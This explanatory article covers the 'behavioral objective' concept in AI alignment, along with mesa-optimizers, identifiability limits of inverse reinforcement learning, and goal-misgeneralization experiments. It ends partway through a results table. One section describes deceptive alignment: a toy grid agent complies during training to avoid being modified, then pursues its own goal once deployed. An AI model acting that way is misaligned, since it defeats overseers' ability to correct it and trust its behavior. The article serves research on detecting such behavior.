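# The Behavioral Objective: Goals Inferred from What a Trained System Does

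## What the behavioral objective is, and how it differs from the base and mesa-objectives

An AI system's behavioral objective is the goal it appears to pursue, judged from its behavior alone. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to distinguish this goal from two other things people can mean by a trained system's goal: the criterion that training used to select the system, and the objective, if there is one, that the system uses internally.

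### Training and the four goals

Most of the discussion assumes reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) so that the agent earns more reward. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A policy therefore specifies what the agent would do after any history, including histories that never came up in training.

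Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behavior and looks for a reward function that the behavior would maximize, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which looks for behavior that earns a lot of a given reward. People make similar inferences informally. Anyone who sees a chess player give up a queen to force checkmate infers that the player cares more about winning than about keeping pieces.

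The intended goal is what designers want the system to do. They can rarely train on it directly, so they train on a reward or loss they can compute, called the base objective. The two often differ. Leike and colleagues mention BLEU, an automatic score for machine translation. It is a poor proxy for the performance researchers care about, and optimizing it directly produces degenerate solutions.

A trained system may or may not have an internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", meaning one level down), and the objective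 it searches with is its mesa-objective. Their example is TreeQN, a network that runs a tree search over predicted future states to help estimate how good each action is. TreeQN's designers built in that search, but the concern is that training could produce something similar without anyone intending it. A system that isn't an optimizer has no mesa-objective, and Hubinger and colleagues say this is generally true of image classifiers.

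Informally, the behavioral objective is whatever the system's behavior appears to optimize. *Risks from Learned Optimization* operationalizes it as "the objective recovered from perfect inverse reinforcement learning", but does not specify what would make IRL perfect. Unlike the mesa-objective, the behavioral objective requires no claim about the system's internals.

The definition comes from Leike and colleagues, who used it for a slightly different purpose. They proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training an agent on that model's rewards. One attraction was that anyone who understood the reward function would know what the agent was optimizing for. But an agent can fall short of its reward function. They called this failure the reward-result gap and defined it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect IRL would recover from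 the agent's policy. The causes they list are rewards that are too sparse or badly scaled, training that stalls because of poor settings, too little exploration, and changes in the environment after training, none of which involves a second optimizer inside the network.

Hubinger and colleagues adopted the idea of a reward-result gap and treated their own problem as one kind of it: if a mesa-optimizer's objective differs from the base objective, its behavior will sooner or later differ from what the base objective rewards. They call the problem of closing the gap between the base and mesa-objectives inner alignment, and the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the intended goal outer alignment. They also describe the reward-result gap as a difference between what a system is observed to do and what its programmers want. This is looser than the definition because it replaces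 the base objective with the intended goal. A translation system that maximizes BLEU perfectly has no reward-result gap in the strict sense, but its users may still dislike the translations.

### The red-door maze

The paper's toy example shows how a behavioral objective can stay hidden during training. Developers train an agent to navigate mazes, using a base objective that gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red, and on those mazes an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise produces the same scores. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would take the same routes, and training would not favor either.

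The developers then put the agent in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. This is a distributional shift, a difference between the situations in training and later ones. The same action now scores differently under the two objectives.

| What the agent does | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" | Objective the behavior points to |
|---|---|---|---|
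| Training: goes to the red door | 1 | 1 | Either one |
| After the shift: reliably goes to the blue door | 1 | 0 | Reaching doors, the base objective |
| After the shift: reliably goes to red objects | 0 | 1 | Reaching red things |
| After the shift: reliably reaches neither | 0 | 0 | Neither; the agent has failed to generalize |

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "robustly aligned" if its objective continues to match the base objective in new situations, and "pseudo-aligned" if it matches only on the training data. Their example of pseudo-alignment is the agent that goes to red objects. This case worries them more than the agent that wanders about and reaches nothing, because the red-seeking agent's ability to navigate carries over to new mazes but its objective does not.

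The example involves a mesa-optimizer, but the table does not depend on one. An agent that plans a route to the nearest red object and an agent with a trained reflex for steering toward red pixels could behave identically in every one of these mazes. They would then share a behavioral objective, but only the planner would have a mesa-objective. The shift also doesn't fully determine the goal, since objectives other than "reach something red" fit a run of visits to red objects.

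### Bottle caps, and why search might matter

This definition is so permissive that, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, arguably any possible system has a behavioral objective, "including bricks and bottle caps". A bottle cap runs no search itself, though it may seem to pursue the outcome of keeping water in a bottle. They explain that a person designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in.

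*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that IRL applied to a bottle cap would recover an objective that assigns 1 if the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The cap maximizes this objective in every situation, because any behavior maximizes an objective written to fit it. For the formal version, the paper cites a construction by Leike and colleagues, which takes a set of acceptable histories and rewards the agent if and only if its history belongs to that set. Leike and colleagues used it to prove that some reward function exists for any behavior a user might want. Applied to a bottle cap, it yields the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. This objective predicts nothing, because nobody could write it down without already knowing how the cap behaves.

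The paper's glossary defines the behavioral objective more narrowly than the main text does, as "what an optimizer appears to be optimizing for". This excludes bottle caps and any neural network that does no internal search. The narrower wording is probably just loose drafting, but taken literally it would defeat much of the term's purpose, because one would have to establish that a system searches internally before using the term to describe its outward behavior. The broader definition is more useful, although it allows some behavioral objectives that are empty.

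The authors expect that optimizers are more likely than other systems to have a behavioral objective worth knowing. A mesa-optimizer selects its outputs because they score well on its mesa-objective. Repeated over many situations, this selection may make its behavior look like a coherent attempt to move the world in some direction. An observer could summarize that behavior briefly and use the summary to predict what the system will do next.

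A footnote qualifies this. It states the assumption that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Search may not be necessary because, as the paper notes elsewhere, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A program that followed such rules would look to any opponent like a player determined not to lose, even though it did no search. Search may not be sufficient because a planner with a badly wrong model of its surroundings might search thoroughly and still act in a way that no short description of a goal would capture.

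### Whether the mesa-objective determines the behavioral objective

For systems that do search, Hubinger and colleagues make a stronger claim: the mesa-objective, and not the base objective, "determines a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective". They set out the relationship in two lines, on the assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

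π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the network's parameters, π_θ is the policy the network follows with those parameters, and E is an expected value. The first line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The second describes the network choosing the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective. Training evaluates only the policy, not the mesa-objective behind it, so any mesa-objective that produces good enough behavior on the training data can result.

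The argument that the mesa-objective "determines" the behavioral objective follows from this. Once training ends, the parameters stop changing and the base objective no longer influences what the system does. The system chooses its actions by how well they score on the mesa-objective. The behavioral objective is inferred from those actions, so it must also depend on the mesa-objective. The authors add that after a distributional shift, behavior should follow the mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective, because the system uses only the mesa-objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness, though humans sometimes decide not to have children. They warn readers not to rely too heavily on the analogy.

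Two cases from later in the same paper put pressure on this claim.

In one example, an agent moves on a 3×3 grid, starting in the bottom left corner. The base objective is to reach the top left corner, A, in as few steps as possible. The agent's mesa-objective is to reach the top right corner, B, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the first two are training. If the agent makes a wrong move during training, the learning algorithm replaces its mesa-objective with the base objective. The agent knows all this. If it goes to B in either training episode, it will go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its mesa-objective and can go to B in the remaining three episodes. The agent therefore goes to A throughout training, even though its objective is to reach B. The paper's term for this is deceptive alignment.

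An observer who applied IRL to the two training episodes would conclude that the agent's goal is to reach A quickly, which matches the base objective exactly but wrongly predicts what the agent does next. An observer who had all five episodes and knew the rule about modification could work out that the agent's goal was B all along. The claim that the mesa-objective determines the behavioral objective therefore holds if "behavior" means the whole policy, as in Leike and colleagues' definition, since the policy already includes what the agent will do in episodes three to five. It does not hold if "behavior" means only what anyone has seen by the end of training. Mikulik, one of the paper's five authors, said something close to this when a commenter named Ofer suggested that the distinction between mesa- and behavioral objectives would help in thinking about deceptive alignment. He answered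 that a behavioral objective of maximizing paperclips is entirely consistent with playing along with the base objective for a while and then defecting, and he doubted that the distinction would be enough on its own.

Hiding the episode number from the agent does not solve the observer's problem either. By the paper's calculation, an agent that could not tell training from deployment would do best by choosing at random, going to B with a probability somewhat above one half. Two visits to A in a row would then be weak evidence about its goal.

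The other case is a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes that the dirt it cleans up is completely destroyed. It therefore cleans and scores highly on the base objective, so training keeps it. If the robot later learns that the dirt still exists somewhere, it will stop cleaning.

This case challenges the claim more than the grid does, because the mesa-objective stays the same throughout. Only a belief changes, and the apparent goal changes with it. Before the correction, an observer would say that the robot aims at a clean room; afterwards, that description no longer fits. Seeing the whole policy, including the moment when the robot stops, helps less here. An observer who assumed that the robot had always understood what happens to dirt would still struggle to find one sensible objective behind both phases.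 To recover "less stuff", the observer has to infer the false belief along with the goal. The case also breaks the assumption behind the two equations, that the mesa-optimizer finds the policy that is actually best for its objective. The robot fails to find that policy, which is why it performs well in training.

After training, the base objective no longer shapes the system. The system's behavior then depends on its mesa-objective, its beliefs, how well it searches, and what situation it thinks it is in.

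### Everitt's objection and Mikulik's reply

If behavior depends on all that, the mesa-objective may not deserve its special status. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the 2018 paper on reward modeling, raised this question in a comment on the blog version of the 2019 paper. He was convinced that the base objective can differ from whatever goal the system ends up with, and he thought this gap was worth exploring, but he was less convinced that the further distinction between mesa- and behavioral objectives was real or important.

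Everitt started from the intentional stance, a method of prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes in *True Believers*. It involves treating an object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett applies it to people, chess computers, thermostats and even apple trees, which he says had better be "cautious about concluding that it is spring" in places with late spring storms. Everitt's example was a tree that behaves as if it maximizes the sunlight on its leaves. This description helps predict the tree's behavior, and it matters little whether any search goes on inside the tree. His other example was a deep Q-network (DQN), a network trained to estimate how much future reward each available action will bring. Once trained on a video game, it behaves as if it maximizes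 the score, without running a search at any given moment.

Everitt also anticipated the reply that the mesa-objective would at least predict behavior better in unfamiliar situations. The DQN agent will keep pursuing the score as long as its estimates generalize, so a behavioral objective can also predict behavior in those situations. A planner that searches over predictions from a learned model of its environment has an explicit mesa-objective, but if the model makes sense only in familiar situations, knowing that objective will not help much in predicting what the planner does elsewhere. Everitt guessed that most of the paper's analysis would still hold without the distinction. If anything, there would be more to worry about, because systems that are not mesa-optimizers can also acquire behavioral objectives.

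The appeal to Dennett still excludes some cases. Dennett considers attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the center of the civilized world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he rejects the attribution because the prediction adds nothing to what everyone already knew about lecterns. The objective of behaving like a bottle cap fails for the same reason. The test of predictive power therefore distinguishes trees from bottle caps without mentioning internal search. Dennett still thinks internal structure matters, however. The mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "desire" is hardly about temperature at all. He argues that only a system with much more internal complexity can support richer and more specific attributions.

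In his reply to Everitt, Mikulik said he was not sure he was right. He wrote that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective is a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that will break down somewhere, and that it helps to know where. Saying that a system looks as if it optimizes for X does not explain why that description works, so it does not help us predict when it will fail. If we can say instead that the system internally evaluates X and uses the result to make decisions, we can expect trouble where the evaluation does not connect properly with the rest of the system. Everitt's planner with the unreliable model is an example. Mikulik agreed that its mesa-objective would not predict its behavior, but thought this supported his view, since someone who knew how the planner worked could foresee the failure.

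He was less happy with the DQN example. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which might count as rudimentary optimization, and he said he was confused about its status. Everitt acknowledged that PPO, a training method that adjusts the policy directly, might have been a better example.

Everitt seems to be right that an explicit objective inside a system doesn't guarantee better predictions. Mikulik does not really dispute that, but he gives a reason to look inside anyway, which the maze illustrates. During training, "goes to doors" and "goes to red things" describe the agent equally well, but someone who could see which feature drives its choices would know what to expect when the doors turned blue. In later comments Mikulik moved some way toward Everitt. He was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are well described as optimizers, as long as people still accepted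 that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to select it. He thought even the intentional stance left room for that. Hubinger stayed closer to the original position. Asked on the podcast AXRP (2021) what optimization is, he mentioned Dennett's stance as one of several existing definitions and said that the paper uses a "very mechanistic" one, which requires that a system actually be searching.

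That choice has a practical drawback. The 2019 paper acknowledges that it will probably be difficult to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because neural networks are hard to interpret and "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. When nobody can tell, internal structure can't provide the warning Mikulik hoped for, and the remaining evidence is behavior.

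## Theory: how much of an objective can be recovered from behavior

The 2019 paper defined the behavioral objective in terms of "perfect" IRL, but neither it nor Leike and colleagues spelled out what that means. A commenter on the blog version of the paper objected that the definition was much less formal than it looked. The definition leaves open whether perfect IRL assumes that the agent acts optimally or allows for biases, what counts as an action, and which reward function is the answer when two fit the behavior equally well.

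Perfect inverse reinforcement learning could mean at least three things. An observer might fit a reward function to the behavior seen so far. With unlimited evidence about what the agent does, the observer might either assume that all of the agent's behavior is optimal or try to correct for its mistakes. The same system can have a different behavioral objective under each meaning.

### Fitting the behavior seen so far

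Suppose five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5. An agent starts in cell 3, and there is a coin in cell 5. The agent makes exactly two moves, each of them one cell to the left or right. It moves right twice and ends up on the coin. At least five reward functions make this the best it could have done:

- 1 for ending on the coin
- 10 for ending on the coin
- 1 for ending in cell 5
- 0 whatever happens
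- 1 for each move that matches what this agent in fact does in that situation, and 0 for any other move

The observer now moves the coin to cell 1 and runs the agent again.

| Candidate reward | Agent goes left, to cell 1 | Agent goes right, to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the coin | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 10 for the coin | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 1 for cell 5 | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| 0 everywhere | Fits | Fits |
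| 1 for whatever the agent does | Fits | Fits |

This test distinguishes a reward for the coin from a reward for the cell, which the first run could not do. But more than one candidate always remains. If the agent goes right, for example, a reward of 1 for every move to the right also fits. The observer could test that by adding cells 6 and 7 and starting the agent in cell 5. An agent that maximizes a reward for ending in cell 5 would step away and come back, while one that maximizes a reward for moving right would end in cell 7. More tests would rule out more candidates, but no test can rule out the last two rows of the table. If the reward is always 0, every behavior does equally well, and the last reward function always fits because it is copied from the agent's behavior.

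IRL algorithms usually have a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard one, which prefers rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and penalizes large rewards. This rules out the all-zero reward, which makes no action better than any other. It can't distinguish the coin reward from the cell 5 reward, because before the coin moves, both assign 1 to the same cell and 0 to all the others.

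In practice, evidence is always finite, so the behavioral objective is a set of objectives. This is awkward for a term that is supposed to help with distributional shift, because the objectives in the set agree about every situation so far but may disagree about the next one.

### Watching an optimal agent in every environment

More evidence would reduce some of this ambiguity, which Amin and Singh divide into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability covers differences that no behavior could reveal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, doesn't change what an agent should do, so a reward of 1 for the coin creates the same incentive as a reward of 10. They also put the constant reward in this category because it is consistent with any behavior. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the agent's behavior in one environment isn't enough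 to distinguish two rewards that really are different, such as a reward for the coin and a reward for cell 5.

In their example of experimental unidentifiability, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a location x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another location, y, is also somewhat rewarding and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one layout, the agent's route shows that it values y. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which gives the observer an idea of how much it values y.

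Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can remove experimental unidentifiability almost entirely. The procedure has two stages:

1. **Find the best and worst states.** The experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions in each, one that stays put and one that switches to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state it values more. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst.
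2. **Place every other state on a scale between them.** In each remaining state, the agent can stay or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. If the worst state is worth 0, the best is worth 1 and the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, then the state is worth 0.7.

The number of experiments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the experimenter will accept. This version of IRL probably has the best claim to being called perfect.

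It depends on strong assumptions, though. The set of states must be finite and the same across environments, rewards must depend only on states, the agent must act optimally in every environment, and the experimenter must see its whole policy in each one. If the agent's reward is constant, the procedure may return anything. Amin and Singh call such complete control over an environment unrealistic, and they also study experimenters with a limited choice of environments. In their simulations, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze misestimated the reward by more than 5 at its worst cell.

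Developers can test a software agent in more ways than a psychologist can test a mouse, since they can run the agent in any simulation they build. The assumption that the agent acts optimally is harder to satisfy. A network trained on ordinary mazes would probably do badly in a world where one of its actions triggers a lottery between two distant rooms, and the experimenter would learn little about its goals from its choices there.

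### What a reward may refer to

Restricting rewards to states also limits which behaviors they can explain. Consider an agent that can stay in its current room or switch between two rooms, X and Y, and that always switches. If rewards depend only on which room the agent arrives in, switching out of X is optimal only if the reward for Y is at least as high as the reward for X, and switching out of Y is optimal only if the reverse is true. The two rewards must therefore be equal, but equal rewards would make any other behavior optimal too.

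Once rewards can depend on actions, a reward of 1 for switching and 0 for staying explains the pacing perfectly. Every policy is then optimal for some reward, because the observer can assign 1 to the action the agent takes and 0 to all others. The construction by Leike and colleagues, mentioned earlier with the bottle caps, applies the same idea to whole histories. They cautioned that in practice a reward model might lack the capacity to represent such a function, or might need an unreasonable amount of data to learn it.

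The same agent can have no informative behavioral objective or a perfectly fitting one, depending on what the observer lets rewards refer to. Letting rewards refer to more things improves the fit but makes the result less useful. If rewards can depend on actions or histories, an observer who assumes the agent is optimal may recover only another encoding of its policy. No agent could be bad at pursuing a goal of this kind, which makes it hard to separate a system's goals from its competence. An observer who already knows what a system would do in every situation also doesn't need its objective to judge whether it is safe. The objective is useful only if it is much shorter than a list of what the system does, or if it predicts something that isn't on the list.

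### Carrying an inferred reward into a new environment

Skalse, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, later studied how much a policy reveals about its objective when observed in only one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) assumes unlimited data and characterizes all the reward functions that remain possible.

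For an agent that is perfectly optimal, what remains is every reward function that makes the same actions best in each state. An agent that is only noisily optimal reveals more. The usual model of such an agent is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to

exp(β Q*(s, a))

where Q*(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and β controls how consistently it picks the better option. A perfect agent shows only that right is better than left. A Boltzmann agent also shows by how much. If β is 1 and it goes right 88% of the time and left 12%, then going right is worth about 2 more.

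Even so, two kinds of change to the reward leave a Boltzmann agent's behavior exactly as it was. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor (how much it values later rewards relative to earlier ones) and Φ is any function that assigns numbers to states. This pays the agent for entering some states and charges it for leaving them, and over a whole run the payments cancel except for an amount that depends on where the agent started.

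The other kind, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, and the agent's true reward is 1 in both cases. A reward of 100 for the first room and −98 for the second has the same average, so it predicts the same behavior. But if the observer applies that reward to a new environment where the action always leads to the second room, the inferred reward for the action is −98, although the true reward is still 1.

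Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the two environments differ. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old behavior perfectly can give that action any expected reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) strengthens the result. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. After any change to the transition probabilities, even a tiny change in a single state, some of the rewards that fit the original behavior are at distance 1 from each other. The same holds if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

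Much more can be recovered when the environment stays the same. According to Skalse and Abate, a reward inferred from a Boltzmann agent then ranks all policies just as the true reward does. A reward inferred from an optimal agent has the same optimal policies as the true one, but may rank the others wrongly. However, people want to know a system's behavioral objective largely to predict what it will do after the environment changes.

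These results show that the observed behavior doesn't guarantee that the observer will infer a reward that works elsewhere. They don't show that a sensible algorithm would pick a reward as strange as 100 and −98. They also rely on letting the reward depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. They don't contradict Amin and Singh, who use many environments. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments for this reason.

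### Allowing for mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behavior. That assumption is a problem in the case of the 2019 paper's cleaning robot, which cleans only because it has a false belief about dirt. A version of perfect IRL that could detect such mistakes would come closer to identifying what the system is trying to do rather than what it does, but it would need some way to tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

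In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behavior alone isn't enough to infer an agent's objective. They describe an agent as a pair of a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. The observer knows the agent's whole policy π and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

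Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, unlike with Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, because a planner can account for whatever the agent does there as well. Applied to the agent that walks to the coin, the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct look like this:

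| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the observed policy | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does | It wants to do anything else and always fails |
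| A sensible planner turned upside down | −1 for the coin | It hates coins and plans as badly as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity does not exclude these four pairs, though most people would reject them all as absurd. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying p to R gives π, so any pair that fits must be roughly at least as complex as the policy itself. The first three pairs come close to this limit because they need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. The upside-down pair takes only slightly more code than the sensible pair it reverses, so simplicity is little help in distinguishing an agent that loves coins from one that hates them. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.

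They conjecture, with informal support but no proof, that for humans the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A realistic account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate) seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and centuries of work have not produced a simple rule for deciding. The conjecture looks less secure for a small artificial agent, because "plans well and wants the coin" could easily be shorter than a table of everything the agent does. Even then, "plans badly and hates the coin" would be only a little longer.

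This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about the agent as it is now, because every pair in the table produces the same policy. It matters when something changes the planner. If more computing power or a corrected belief made the agent better at getting what it wants, a coin lover would collect coins faster and a coin hater would start to avoid them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People agree about other people's goals as often as they do because they share such assumptions, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

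An observer who does make such an assumption will probably get it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which errors are tolerable. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find a reward with the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about β. The assumption of perfect optimality tolerates no error. None of these assumptions is safe if the observer is even mildly wrong about the agent's discount factor or the transition probabilities it plans with. An observer could make the last error with the cleaning robot, which plans with a false picture of what happens to dirt.

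Small errors about the policy itself can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. The coin example illustrates one reason. A Boltzmann agent that likes coins very slightly and one that dislikes them very slightly both move almost at random. Their goals are opposite, but their policies are so similar that a tiny error about how often the agent goes right is enough to mistake one goal for the other.

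### Goals relative to a range of environments

If no reading of perfect IRL gives a single answer, one response is to define objectives by the evidence behind them. A participant in a 2021 online discussion of alignment terminology tried this, building on Amin and Singh's experimenter. In the first version of the proposal, an agent's mesa-objective was any objective consistent with what it does in every possible environment, and its behavioral objective was any objective consistent with what it does in the environments that someone has tested. The proposal is useful when an agent that seemed to pursue X does badly at X after a shift, because it makes it possible to distinguish an agent that lost the ability to pursue X from one that never had X as its objective.

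The same person later withdrew the definitions and swapped them. The original version wrongly assumed that an agent always acts in line with its mesa-objective. A human may aim at happiness and still often do things that don't maximize it. In the revised version, the behavioral objective is what the agent's behavior reveals across all possible environments, which is closer to what "perfect" IRL suggests. A mesa-objective is what its behavior reveals across some limited range of environments, and an agent may have a different one for each range. Testing every environment might rule out every reward except the constant one. That could mean the system pursues nothing coherently, or pursues different things in different environments.

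Another participant doubted that anyone can cleanly separate an agent from its environment and put the "same" agent in a different one. This is manageable for software in a simulator, because the programmer defines the boundary between agent and environment.

Deception is a more serious problem for the revised proposal. If the range includes only the training episodes, the revised definition makes "reach A" the mesa-objective of the deceptive agent on the 3×3 grid, even though its internal objective is "reach B" the whole time. Choosing a range of environments clearly defines the goal an agent appears to have within that range, but it can't replace the original, internal definition of a mesa-objective.

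## Experiments with game-playing agents: misalignment without assuming an inner optimizer

Many systems do no internal search, so the mesa-objective can't explain what went wrong in them. Suppose a maze contains keys and locked chests, and an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, using up one key each time. If keys are scarce during training, a small feedforward network (one that passes each observation once through a fixed series of layers) can do well by learning to head for the nearest key. In a maze with far more keys than chests, it will keep collecting keys it can't use. This behavior doesn't require search, so the network may have no mesa-objective to call misaligned, but "it collects keys" is still a good description of what it does.

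### Objective robustness

Hubinger's post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines two terms that apply to such systems, without reference to search. An agent is objective robust if acting optimally on its behavioral objective would also be acceptable under its base objective. The key collector lacks this property. An agent is capability robust if it still performs well on its behavioral objective in situations unlike those in training, which rules out an agent that freezes in an unfamiliar maze.

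In this scheme, inner alignment is only one route to objective robustness. Hubinger reasons that a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective, so if the mesa-objective is acceptable, the behavioral objective should be too. But a system with no mesa-objective can also be objective robust. Objective robustness and outer alignment together give what he calls intent alignment, meaning that acting optimally on the behavioral objective would be acceptable to humans. If the system is also capability robust, it should take no actions that people would judge harmful. A reviewer of the post questioned this last step, using the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system, where it is hard to say which capability has failed to generalize.

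In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), Abram Demski objected to Hubinger's use of the word "intent". Hubinger defined intent alignment by the behavioral objective, which depends on what the system accomplishes, so the definition is really about impact. Demski proposed defining it by the mesa-objective instead. Inner and outer alignment would then add up to intent alignment, and the scheme would be easier to explain to beginners. But the new definition covers only systems that have a mesa-objective, and the scheme leaves out objective robustness, which Demski thought was a bit of a shame.

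Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, preferred to talk about generalization. Developers would first try to get the behavior they want in training, then try to ensure that the system behaves acceptably on other inputs. In the comments on Demski's post, Shah wrote that he was pessimistic about mesa-objectives, in the usual sense of the term, existing in actual systems. He also saw a practical advantage in his approach, which was that developers could limit the requirement of acceptable behavior to inputs that are reasonably likely to occur. Demski asked how he would define "acceptable" without a notion of intent. Shah replied that he didn't hope to, and was happy for "acceptable" to mean "trying to do what we want". His approach avoids assuming an explicit internal objective, but someone still has to judge what the system is trying to do.

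The ambiguity of perfect IRL also makes Hubinger's distinction between the two kinds of robustness ambiguous. If IRL assumes that the agent is optimal, no system can fail at its own behavioral objective, so every failure, even freezing in an unfamiliar maze, counts as a failure of objective robustness.

### Agents and devices

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization without assuming an inner optimizer. It occurs when an agent earns little reward after a distributional shift because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward, which the paper calls the behavioral objective. Confusingly, the paper uses "intended objective" for the training reward, which is the base objective.

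The definition needs a test for whether an agent is still pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues took theirs from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who had turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It compares two ways of predicting a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions that an observer has recorded:

1. **Treat the system as an agent.** The observer lists possible rewards R and gives each a prior probability η(R). For each reward, the observer works out how likely an agent pursuing it would be to produce the trajectory. The weighted average is p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R).
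2. **Treat the system as a device.** The observer does the same for a list of fixed rules that map observations directly to actions, which gives p_dev(τ).
3. **Compare the two.** If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev). Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the system earns little reward but the agent description predicts its trajectories better on average.
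4. **Infer the objective.** The probability of each reward, given the trajectory, is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R). The result is a distribution over behavioral objectives, so the observer doesn't have to settle on one.

A system can count as an agent here without doing any search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. This supports Everitt's view that a goal can be a useful description of a system that doesn't search. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "start heating when it's too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting".

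A system can also turn out to have no goal under this test, because the device description may be the better one. The observer can rule out the trivial objective of doing whatever the system does by leaving it off the list of rewards. However, the result then depends on the observer's lists and priors, which play the same role as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

Langosco and colleagues ran the test on a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate reward was given for reaching one particular cell, and the agent model allowed for random errors at an unknown rate. Each move by a device depended on what was in front of it. The table gives negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction.

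| Behavior | Agent | Device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; takes the shortest path there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
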